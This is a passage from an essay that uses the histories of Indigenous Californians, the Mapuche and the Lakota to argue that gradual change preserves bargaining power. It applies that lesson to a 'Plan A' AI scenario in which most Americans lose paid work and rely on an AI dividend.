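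Rapid change can also destroy a people's power. In 1847, Indigenous Californians still far outnumbered outsiders. If settlers had arrived over two centuries, governments might have needed agreements with Indigenous Californians for much of that time, as Spain did with the Mapuche. The gold rush removed that need within a few years. Even if the Mapuche only postponed their defeat, about eight generations lived independently in the meantime.

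Time and power are hard to separate, but time seems to help people most while they still have enough power to use it. The Lakota obtained their treaty in 1868, after the army had failed to defeat them, and could not have obtained it ten years later. They still lost the Black Hills, but the treaty gave them the claim that they eventually won in court.

People would still lose bargaining power during the delay under Plan A. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year at its fastest, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. A dividend from the AI economy supports the rest. By then most people could no longer threaten to strike, although superintelligence would still be several years away. They would have to secure the dividend, and a say in how AI develops, while employers and governments still needed them.
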